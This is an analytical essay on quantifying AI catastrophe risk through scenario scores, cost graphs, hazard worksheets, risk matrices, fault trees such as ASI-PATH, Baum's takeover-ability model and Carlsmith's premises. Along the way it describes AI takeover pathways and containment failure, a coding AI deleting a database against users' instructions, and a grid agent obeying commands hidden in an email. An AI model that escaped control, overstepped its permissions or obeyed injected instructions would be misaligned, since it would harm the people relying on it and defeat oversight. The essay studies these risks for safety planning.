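Sorting two catastrophes shows the official how they differ, but not which to worry about more. Martin scored the stories in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. The report covers catastrophes that result from human decisions about AI, such as wars and totalitarian takeovers. It builds on a 2019 survey in which researchers estimated the probability of five kinds of AI catastrophe. They disagreed widely, and their median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7. Their median estimate for everything outside the five kinds was 20%.

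All of Martin's stories start from roughly the same world, ten to twenty years in the future. In that world, AI is used in almost every human activity, regulation is haphazard, and people widely expect superintelligence within a decade. A shared baseline is a simple way to remove one difference between stories, and it's surprising that more authors don't use one.

Martin scores each story from 1 to 10 for plausibility, given the baseline, and for severity, which is the chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe (an irreversible loss of humanity's long-term potential). In "Misaligned Metrics", companies rush out unreliable AI products that invent news, misdiagnose patients and misjudge welfare claims, and misinformation gradually paralyses politics and science. The story scores 7 for plausibility and 2 for severity.

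The scores rest on "initial intuition and judgement", according to the report. The problem of the class also applies to Martin's 7. Weak forms of the story seem very likely to Martin, but an especially bad form seems less likely because it would happen only if society made almost no coherent response. Readers can't tell how much of the 7 reflects each form. The 7 also doesn't mean a 70% probability, since Martin cautions that a story can continue existing trends and still be less likely than not.

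Martin also judged whole categories, and concluded that war was the biggest threat, with moderate plausibility and high severity. Most of the individual war stories were "highly conjunctive", meaning that many things would have to happen together. The category is more plausible than any one story because it includes all the ways a war could start. For futures that look acceptable to people but contain, say, vast animal suffering, Martin entered question marks, which was more honest than giving a number.

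### Putting a price on loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to measure stories about loss of control instead of relying on intuition. They wanted to plot the stories on a graph, and first had to decide which ones qualified.

Two authors who give different probabilities of "loss of control" may be talking about different events, because definitions of the term conflict. The EU's Code of Practice defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding AI that wiped a company's database after users had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the Code's definition covers this case because people failed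 to direct the system reliably, but the report's definition does not because they regained control easily. Authors also disagree about how capable the AI must be. Some have superintelligence in mind, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

Stix and colleagues looked for loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario if it gave a detailed account of how the outcome came about, either as a story or as an argument. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Of those, only 12 described an outcome specific enough for the team to estimate its economic cost, and four of the 12 were about human extinction.

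The graph has one axis for severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly, and one for persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. Economic cost stands in for both. The team's reasoning is that worse disasters cost more, and so do longer ones. They converted the cost to a score of up to about 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale, an event costing $1.4 billion scores 62, and human extinction, which the team prices at $543.5 trillion, scores almost exactly 100. The $1.4 billion figure comes from a threshold the US government has used for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. The team calls an event below this threshold a "deviation". Above it, loss of control is either "bounded", meaning people can eventually contain it, or "strict", meaning it is permanent and affects all of humanity. Eight of the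 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

The team found persistence too hard to estimate separately, so they used the same estimate for both of the graph's axes. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph cannot distinguish a terrible but brief disaster from a milder one that nobody can stop. AI 2027 shares its position with three other accounts of extinction, one of which is a philosophical argument with five premises. Christiano's part 1 is missing from the graph because the team excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain.

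Stix and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the graph experimental, say that cost may not be the perfect measure, and warn readers not to treat the boundaries as exact. They also suspect that extinction is overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They do not try to estimate likelihood.

The graph is weak evidence for their conclusion that "loss of control" should exclude today's small incidents. No scenario fell below the $1.4 billion line, but that is to be expected because people who write catastrophe scenarios write about catastrophes. There may still be good practical reasons to keep the term for serious events.

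The prices depend heavily on how the team read each story. In one story, AI systems black out parts of the power grid. The team assumed that 5–15% of electricity demand in the EU and the US would go unmet for three months, which gave a price of about $2.3 trillion. In another, a security AI locks people out of hospitals, ports and banks. The team based its price on a hurricane striking the whole United States, and got $1.3 trillion for a hurricane like Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in 2012, and $25.4 trillion for one like Maria, which devastated Puerto Rico in 2017.

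The clearest case is a pair of stories about engineered pandemics. In Barnett and Gillen's story, an AI helps terrorists release biological weapons that throw "the world into chaos". Stix and colleagues took this to mean something like COVID-19 and estimated the cost at $14.4 trillion. In Bengio and colleagues' story, an AI releases a virus and "a significant number of people could die". Here Stix and colleagues used the Black Death as a guide, assumed that 25–35% of humanity dies, and estimated the cost at $120 trillion, about eight times as much. Neither passage gives a death toll, so the difference comes almost entirely from how they interpreted "chaos" and "significant".

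## What do hazard lists and risk matrices add, and where do they mislead?

The Apollo Research team had only a few words to go on when they estimated the cost of what another writer had called "chaos". At an oil refinery, the people who run the plant would meet to agree on what such a word meant before anyone attached a figure to it. Engineers call this meeting a hazard identification study, or HazID, and hold one before building a plant and sometimes before a job as small as replacing old pipes. Afterwards they often use a risk matrix to decide which hazards to deal with first.

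### A HazID, step by step

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review hosted by the University of Oxford, describes a HazID as structured brainstorming, usually early in a project. Suppose the grid company in the blackout story holds one before it lets the AI agent change relay settings. The meeting might go like this:

1. The chair sets the limits. The group will consider one year of operation and will cover the agent, the relays and the control room, but not how the AI company trained the model.
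2. The group divides the system into parts and goes through each part with a list of prompts, such as "wrong command", "no command" and "outsider gains access".
3. For each hazard that comes up, members write down what could set it off and the worst outcome they find believable.
4. They list the safeguards already in place and ask whether each would work on a bad day.
5. They agree on further action and name someone to carry it out.

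The worksheet could then look like this, again with invented entries:

| Hazard | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can change relay settings | Its instructions cover interruptions but not equipment limits | Relays fail to isolate a fault; long blackout in a heatwave | Human approval; monthly audit | Delay every change by one day |
| Agent reads emails from contractors | An outsider hides commands in an email | Agent switches off part of the network | Spam filter | Stop the agent acting on emails |
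| Operators depend on the agent | The AI provider's servers fail | Staff balance the grid by hand; short blackouts | Written manual, last used two years ago | Practise every three months |

The first row is the accident from the story. The group found the other two only by working through the prompts, and neither would make a compelling story.

Much depends on who attends the meeting. An engineer who works nights could tell the others how many notices she approves without reading them closely. If only managers attend, they may well write "human approval" without examining it further.

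### The same hazard on a risk matrix

The worksheet doesn't show which row to worry about most. For that, the company estimates the likelihood and severity of each hazard and looks up the combination on a grid:

| Likelihood in one year | Under 10 deaths | 10–100 deaths | 100–1,000 deaths | Over 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 100 | Reduce | Reduce | Stop | Stop |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Watch | Reduce | Reduce | Stop |
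| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Accept | Watch | Reduce | Reduce |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | Accept | Accept | Watch | Reduce |

The company can now put its work in rough order. The blackout, with a likelihood of 1 in 2,000 and about 900 deaths, falls under "Reduce". So does the hidden email, if the group estimates a likelihood of 1 in 500 and 40 deaths. The company only needs to watch a server failure with a likelihood of 1 in 200 and three deaths.

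People can also use the grid to check whether a safeguard is worth having. Risk managers distinguish the inherent risk, before any safeguards, from the residual risk once safeguards are in place. If the one-day delay cuts the likelihood of the blackout to 1 in 20,000, the hazard moves down a row, from "Reduce" to "Watch".

### The case for using them on AI

The main recommendation for using risk matrices comes from Koessler and Schuett (2023). In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, they found more than 100 risk assessment techniques in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and chose ten that AI companies could use. HazID is not among the ten, but risk matrices are one of only three techniques they "strongly" recommend. A matrix is easy to use and to explain to a board. It also lets a company compare the risk of an AI catastrophe with its financial and legal risks,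 and so consider it when deciding where to spend money.

Koessler and Schuett suggest two changes to the usual risk matrix. They would add a category above "catastrophic", called "global", because one existing matrix for AI counts a single death as "catastrophic" and so would give it the same severity as the end of civilisation. They would also give severity more weight than likelihood, because estimates of likelihood are so uncertain.

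On most risk matrices, an improbable event with an intolerable outcome still calls for action. A matrix can also correct the common mistake of dismissing a sudden leap in AI ability because it seems improbable.

Ziosi and colleagues observe that AI companies' safety policies, like many published risk estimates, concentrate on what a model can do. Hazard identification (HazID) worksheets could help correct this, because anyone completing one would also have to enter a cause, a consequence and a safeguard.

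Koessler and Schuett write that their ten techniques "will not be sufficient" for catastrophic risks from AI, and that companies also need methods designed for AI, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Hazard lists and risk matrices suit a pipe or a pump better than a general-purpose model, which has no fixed list of uses. An AI company could also fill in worksheets carefully while neglecting the harder question of how to give a system the right goals.

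Safety engineers also rely on small accidents as warnings. An old industrial rule of thumb is that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody, so a plant can prevent major injuries by investigating the harmless accidents. This could work for AI if systems become dangerous gradually. If a system improved itself so fast that nobody could recover from the first serious accident, there would be no near misses to study.

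The safeguards column is the hardest to fill in. A refinery has years of records on how often its valves stick, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, many AI safeguards are so new that nobody has a sustained record of how they perform in real use. Public databases of AI incidents offer limited help, because many consist of voluntary reports and so may reflect which incidents attracted publicity.

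### Extinction on a refinery's grid

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by someone who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. It gives the author's own views, not the institute's. According to the essay, a well-run American oil company accepts, very roughly, a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of one death from any single source, which is about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. When an accident could kill hundreds or thousands, assessors use an extended risk matrix and expect several layers of protection.

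The engineer then asks, as refinery staff would, how bad the worst credible outcome could be. Credible outcomes include an exploding reactor but not a meteor strike. For AI, the engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome. For its likelihood, the essay uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded. The result does not fit on the grid, so the essay concludes that a larger risk matrix is needed.

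The engineer gives several reasons not to take the comparison at face value. The survey figure covers the total risk from a whole field, while a refinery's rating covers one source of danger over one year. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI and the lives of future people.

A 5% chance spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, the same likelihood as the blackout. Dividing the risk among several companies would lower each one's share further. But extinction would kill about nine million times as many people as the blackout, so the risk would still be far beyond anything a refinery accepts. The engineer likewise argues that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) too high. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton decided during the Manhattan Project that he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere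 was above three in a million.

The matrix adds no evidence that the survey figure is right. The engineer thinks the true likelihood is much higher, and a sceptic could enter one in a billion. The comparison is strongest as a criticism of people who accept the high figures and continue anyway, including the heads of some AI companies. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.

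### Can a matrix rank 24 AI risks?

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025. Experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk.

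The experts did not have to choose a single severity for each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels, which the study defined for ten kinds of harm. Two of the ten were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
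| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

An outcome could also count as catastrophic without killing anyone, for example if democracy collapsed worldwide.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies take no new precautions. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

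Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not ask about the total risk. It would therefore be wrong to combine these figures as if the risks were independent, which would turn eighteen 10% chances into an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons.

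Suppose a planner puts the results on a matrix with a likelihood band of 5% to 25%, like one in the UK government's National Risk Register. With pragmatic precautions, the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and about 12% for every risk, so all 24 fall in the same cell. The planner cannot tell from the matrix whether to address toxic chatbot content or AI-designed weapons first.

A finer grid would separate some of these risks, but perhaps not reliably. Among the five risks with the highest average severity, the estimated chance of catastrophe without new precautions ranges from 12.8%, for false information, to 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. Even these two estimates have 95% confidence intervals that overlap slightly (8.9–18.1% and 16.9–26.4%). The risks crowd together partly because the experts are uncertain, and a finer grid can't remove that uncertainty.

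Average severity helps even less. The top five scores are nearly identical (3.49, 3.49, 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44). An average also treats the levels as evenly spaced, though the step from 3 to 4 is very different from the step from 4 to 5. A risk with an even chance of level 2 or level 5 has the same 3.5 average as one with an even chance of level 3 or level 4, but only the first could kill more than a million people. The study's separate figures for the chance of catastrophe are much more informative.

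Those figures depend on a very broad top level, "catastrophic", which includes both a $100 billion loss and extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes described within a level may not be equally bad, and that a $50 billion loss falls into a gap between levels 4 and 5. They also cite forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The definition probably explains much of that difference, but the respondents differed too. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

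### How a matrix can put the wrong risk first

Besides producing ties, a risk matrix may rank hazards in the wrong order. In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox argues that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Suppose two likelihood bands meet at 10%, and one severity band runs from 10 million to 100 million deaths. Risk A has an 11% chance of killing 11 million people. Risk B has a 9% chance of killing 99 million. They share a severity column, but A is one row higher, so A comes first. The expected deaths are:

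A: 0.11 × 11 million = 1.21 million

B: 0.09 × 99 million = 8.91 million

The expected loss from B is about seven times greater. Kaplan and Garrick objected to judging risks by this kind of multiplication, but even without multiplying, few planners who saw the original figures would put A first, because B is almost as likely as A and would kill nine times as many people.

Two risks in the same cell can differ even more. If the lower likelihood band runs from 1% to 10%, its cell in that column includes both a 1% chance of 10 million deaths and a 10% chance of 100 million. The second risk has a hundred times the expected deaths of the first. Critics call this range compression.

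Risks A and B also fit a wider pattern in which the more severe risk is less likely. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, reports that a matrix can be "worse than useless" in such cases, because choosing at random would give a better ranking. The matrix ranks every pair like A and B wrongly, while random choice would get about half of them right. AI hazards could easily follow this pattern, since they might range from frequent small errors to very rare disasters.

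As in stories, the level of detail can mislead on a matrix, and Koessler and Schuett warn that comparisons are invalid unless it is consistent. If the grid company lists its blackout ten times, once for each kind of fault that could start it, and gives each entry a likelihood of 1 in 20,000, each is rated "Watch" instead of "Reduce", though the total danger is unchanged. Someone could do this deliberately to avoid expensive precautions. The company can't correct the problem by adding up the ratings, because there is no rule for how many "Watch" entries equal one "Reduce".

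For AI catastrophe, the severity axis has the same defect as the Apollo team's graph, because every extinction scenario belongs in the last column. Adding columns for a hundred million or a billion deaths would separate extinction from lesser disasters, but it wouldn't distinguish between extinction scenarios. Only the rows, which show likelihood, can do that, and likelihood is what people know least about.

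Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how poorly existing safeguards would cope. This seems sensible, since a company can inspect its own safeguards more easily than it can predict a catastrophe. It could inspect them using a bow-tie diagram, which maps the safeguards around an unwanted event. But people would still be rating AI safeguards with very little evidence of how well they work.

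### Sorting and discussion

Defenders reply that critics expect too much of matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, says that a matrix keeps a workshop focused, helps people present complicated information, and prompts discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. He also quotes and agrees with Cox's conclusion that people should use matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments".

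The UK's National Risk Register is a careful example of a risk matrix. The government uses it to sort dangers as different as floods and terrorist attacks. Assessors rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger, which makes them less likely to combine the likelihood of a mild version with the damage of a severe one. Each of the five likelihood categories has a numerical range, such as 5% to 25%, and covers probabilities five times greater than the category below. Two departments that disagree about whether something is "likely" can therefore check whether they also disagree about its probability. The five impact categories only rank severity, so an impact of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

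The defence is reasonable for a mixed list like that one. If one risk is in a higher band than another for both likelihood and severity, its expected loss must be greater, so the grid ranks the two correctly. Errors like the one with A and B arise when risks share a band, or when one is more likely and the other is more severe. A government comparing local floods with a pandemic will find many clear cases, but an AI company comparing several possible catastrophes will find few, because those risks mostly fall in the last column.

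The popularity of risk matrices is a weak argument for using them. A review in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* found 68 papers that each showed a matrix in use and recommended matrices as best practice, but it also listed their known flaws, including people's tendency to choose the middle categories.

Keeping the original numbers helps regulators compare risks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice allows an AI company to report a risk as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or to give ranges for the probability and the damage in euros. Two companies that both report "unlikely" and "high" may mean very different things, and numerical ranges would let a regulator see the difference. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ordered categories entirely with probability distributions.

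MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* offers something in between. It plots each of the 24 risks as a point, with a line to a second point showing where precautions would move it. On such a plot, A and B would be close in likelihood and far apart in severity, and nobody would have to decide which side of a 10% line they belonged on. A planner would still need to know where the likelihoods came from. In the MIT study, they came from experts' overall judgement, without a chain of causes that anyone could check.

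## What does a fault tree of an AI catastrophe show?

Someone drawing a fault tree has to spell out the chain of causes behind a risk. They put one unwanted outcome, the top event, at the top and write its possible causes underneath. They then do the same for each cause until they reach causes they can estimate or prevent.

### Gates and cut sets

A small fault tree could supply the reasoning behind the blackout's likelihood of 1 in 2,000 a year, again with invented figures:

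- Long blackout (AND)
  - Relays cannot isolate a fault (OR)
    - Agent's loosened settings take effect (AND)
      - AI agent loosens the settings
      - Engineer approves the change
    - Hackers switch the relays off
  - A line fault occurs before anyone restores the relays

The words in brackets are gates. Under an AND gate, everything on the next level down has to happen. Under an OR gate, any one item is enough. The formulas for two causes are:

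P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction stops the analyst from counting the cases in which both happen twice.

Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of loosening the settings in a given year, and the engineer would approve the change 90% of the time. That route has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Hackers add 0.001, so the relays are out of action in about 1% of years. If a line fault follows in 5% of those cases, the chance of a long blackout is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 a year.

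A cut set is any set of causes sufficient for the top event. It is minimal if taking away any one cause would prevent the event. This tree has two minimal cut sets:

- loosened settings, approval and a line fault (probability 0.00045)
- hackers and a line fault (probability 0.00005)

The first set accounts for 90% of the risk, so the company might start by redesigning the approval screen. But the second needs only two things to go wrong, and the estimate for hackers may be little better than a guess. Line faults appear in both sets, so cutting back the trees near the power lines would reduce the risk from both.

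### Barrett and Baum's tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a much larger tree called ASI-PATH. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. The scenario starts with a "seed" AI that can improve its own software or hardware. This AI produces a series of ever more intelligent AIs, a process called a takeoff.

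The second layer has two branches, and both must occur. In one, the takeoff produces a superintelligence with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. In the other, the superintelligence acts unsafely. Each branch has three conditions beneath it:

| Branch | Condition | Why it might not hold |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains a decisive advantage | A takeoff to superintelligence is possible | People may be unable to build an AI that can keep improving itself |
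| | Someone creates a seed AI | Review boards stop the dangerous projects |
| | Containment fails | Developers cut the AI off from the world, or other AIs restrain it |
| AI acts unsafely | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Developers give it safe goals that survive self-improvement |
| | The AI does not make its own goals safe | Very intelligent minds may become cooperative by themselves |
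| | Nothing deters the AI | Someone convinces it that an attack is not in its interest |

The catastrophe requires all six conditions, so the tree has a single minimal cut set at this level, and blocking any one condition prevents the catastrophe. Some conditions are harder to block than others. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that nothing could deter an AI with such an advantage.

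Further layers break the conditions down. A seed AI could be a new design or a software copy of a human brain. Copying a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. New designs include an AI with general abilities like a person's and one that is good at little except AI research.

An ordinary fault tree shows causes but not what anyone could do about them. Barrett and Baum added decision nodes, borrowed from influence diagrams, to show how choices affect later events. The five decisions are whether to set up review boards for risky research, encourage safety research, enhance human abilities, confine the AI, and have other AIs enforce limits on it. Arrows connect each decision to the events it could change. Enhancing human abilities connects only to slow takeoffs, because even enhanced people could not keep up with a fast one. Review boards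 have a separate arrow to each kind of seed AI, because a large, dedicated project may be easier for them to stop than an AI that emerges from existing networks.

Barrett and Baum treated each event in the tree as either true or false and gave no probabilities. They considered many of the quantities highly uncertain, and thought estimating them rigorously would take far more research than one paper allowed. They wanted others to add probabilities later, but argued that even without them, people could use the tree to identify which early events to monitor.

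The tree is partly out of date. It has a large branch for copying brains but none for language models. One of its two main approaches to safe goals is to prove mathematically, before launch, that the AI's goals will stay safe. Barrett and Baum also based the whole tree on a self-improving seed AI, though they acknowledged that AI could do great harm in other ways. They assumed, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. The tree therefore leaves out the gradual loss of control described in the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The idea of self-improvement is less dated, and the AI 2027 team's forecasts depend on a version of it.

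### Six coin flips

Some invented numbers, which are not Barrett and Baum's, show how the tree behaves. If each of the six conditions has a probability of 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%.

If each has a probability of 0.8, it is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

Two people could therefore disagree only mildly about every condition and still differ by a factor of about 17 on the result.

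As with the steps of a story, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If containment has failed, the developers were probably careless or the AI unusually capable, and either way their attempts to give it safe goals have probably failed too. Someone who considers six conditions in isolation might give each a probability of 0.5, for a total of about 1.6%. But if the first has a probability of 0.5 and each of the other five has a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, the total is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 16%, ten times as high. The same problem arises with safeguards that tend to fail together.

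### Later models

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project added some of the missing routes. Its diagram has two main kinds of outcome. In one, a misaligned AI or a coalition gains a decisive advantage, much as in ASI-PATH. In the other, nobody gains such an advantage, but people lose control to a population of AI systems. The second kind covers both parts of Christiano's essay and a case in which the AIs do what people want, but competition between people destroys most of what they value.

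The diagram is a network, so one factor can affect several outcomes. Faster progress, for example, leaves people less time to correct a misbehaving AI and widens the leading developer's advantage. Analysts can turn such a diagram into a Bayesian network by attaching probabilities to its links. The project's members admitted that their logic was too binary. They left out the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control, as well as worlds in which only some AIs are aligned.

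Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, went the other way and used a much simpler model. It lists six abilities an AI might need to take over: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. A seventh characteristic is having dangerous goals. The risk is

R = P_T(C₁, …, C₆) × P_K(C₇)

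where P_T is the probability that the AI could take over and P_K is the probability that, if it could, a catastrophe would follow. Baum didn't multiply the six abilities together, because they help one another. An AI that is good at manipulating people can talk an employee into revealing a password, for example, and so needs less skill at hacking. Baum also warned that the list may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover, and called the model "lightly structured".

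Baum concluded that language models of GPT-4's generation fell well short of what a takeover requires, above all in strategizing. That finding is weak evidence about current models, but Baum's list of requirements is still useful because anyone can repeat the comparison with a newer model. Baum wrote, for instance, that the danger would be much greater if language models did most of the leading research on language models. The AI 2027 team's recent estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that this has become less remote. Baum left out some detail because a thorough list of what an AI needs for a takeover could help someone build such an AI.

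In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built an online tree in which visitors enter their own probabilities. As Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains, each branch divides possible worlds into two groups that do not overlap. The first split is between worlds where AI makes the catastrophe more likely and worlds where it doesn't:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

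Here E is the catastrophe and A is the first group of worlds. Someone who puts A at 60%, with a 20% chance of catastrophe in those worlds and 2% in the rest, gets an overall probability of catastrophe of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 12.8%. Further splits depend on whether the danger comes from one AI or several and, if one, whether that AI has any model of the catastrophe and expects to cause it.

An advantage of this design over ASI-PATH is that the tree can't leave out a route altogether, because every world falls on one side of each split. But a complete tree may still omit questions people care about. Commenters complained that this one didn't cover how fast AI would improve, whether current safety techniques would keep working, or whether governments would act.

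The tree's makers say that building it led them to scenarios they had missed. They had assumed that a dangerous AI would want the disaster. When they tried to divide the possible worlds properly, they noticed that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI could cause one by mistake, and they now consider this much more likely than they did before. This is only their own account, and writing a story might have led them to the same idea, but it is a good example of how a tree can help identify risks as well as estimate them.

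### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known numerical version is really an argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems in question outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would let them do. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

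| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
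| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's argument can be drawn as a fault tree with one AND gate and six causes. Carlsmith was unsure of the 5% result. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%.

Laying out the steps lets a reader change one without starting again. For example, someone who now regards the first premise as certain would get about 8% instead of 5%. But they should also reconsider the third premise, because if such systems arrive early, researchers will have had less time to learn how to make them safe.

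### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics argue that this method tends to give estimates that are too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance and multiplied them to get about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

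Yudkowsky described three errors:

- People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has already won four improbable victories is stronger than the forecaster thought.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome.
- They avoid very high probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages.

The third error is the reverse of the conjunction fallacy. Each half of a split step should get a higher probability than the whole step, but people are reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95%, so extra detail makes the outcome look less likely than it is.

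Silver's forecast is only one case, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it suggests that Silver's later stages were not properly conditional on the earlier ones. But that is a mistake in applying a sound method. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimates Yudkowsky had called an "egregious" example, replied that they were already conditional. Another participant, who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

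Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and called the estimate a lower bound, since a catastrophe could occur even if some of the six premises were false. As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith was already used to the longer version and tried to keep the numbers consistent.

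The short version is more useful for a comparison with Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares thought Carlsmith's total was much too low and suspected the multiple-stage fallacy even in his own figures. Yet he gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. The number of stages can't explain the gap between their totals, because both used three.

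Replacing Carlsmith's figures with Soares's one at a time shows which disagreement matters most. Soares's figure for whether such systems are feasible by 2070 would alone raise Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5% to 6%. His figure for how hard safe systems are to build would alone raise it to 12%, and his figure for the last premise, that unsafe systems go on to disempower humanity, would alone raise it to 22%. So the two would do best to argue about that premise first. Even then, they might be arguing about different things, since Soares had a somewhat broader class of AI in mind.

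Soares and Lifland also objected to Carlsmith's framing of the question. In a review of the report, Lifland argues that Carlsmith should ask how people might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might avoid catastrophe. If survival requires several things to go right, survival belongs under the AND gate. Six coin flips then give a 1.6% chance of survival rather than of disaster.

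*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the general rule that a disaster under an AND gate can't be more probable than any of its conditions, and a disaster under an OR gate can't be less probable than any of them. Someone with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from either framing, but people who put 50% wherever they are unsure will not. According to *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, the opposite error is just as easy. Ten independent routes to disaster at 10% each give a total of 65%, and an alarmed author can always raise the total by adding more routes.

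### Changing the structure

A tree with only AND gates understates the risk if it leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Suppose the six conditions of ASI-PATH give a 1.6% chance of catastrophe, and Christiano's gradual route, which the tree omits, has an independent 10% chance. The chance of catastrophe by at least one route is then 1 − (0.984 × 0.9), or about 11%. Adding the missing route changes the total far more than any reasonable adjustment to the 1.6% would, and experiments suggest that people seldom notice when a branch is missing.

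Choosing the wrong gate can distort the result as much. Barrett and Baum didn't know which of four safety measures a seed AI would need before its takeoff, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of a problem is 6% when any one measure is enough, because all four must fail, and 94% when all four are necessary, because a single failure is sufficient.

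Barrett and Baum were open about that gate, but their description of another is confusing. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" the containment of the superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they write that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off "and" nobody contains it. If two independent safeguards each fail half the time, the chance of failure is 75% with "or" and 25% with "and".

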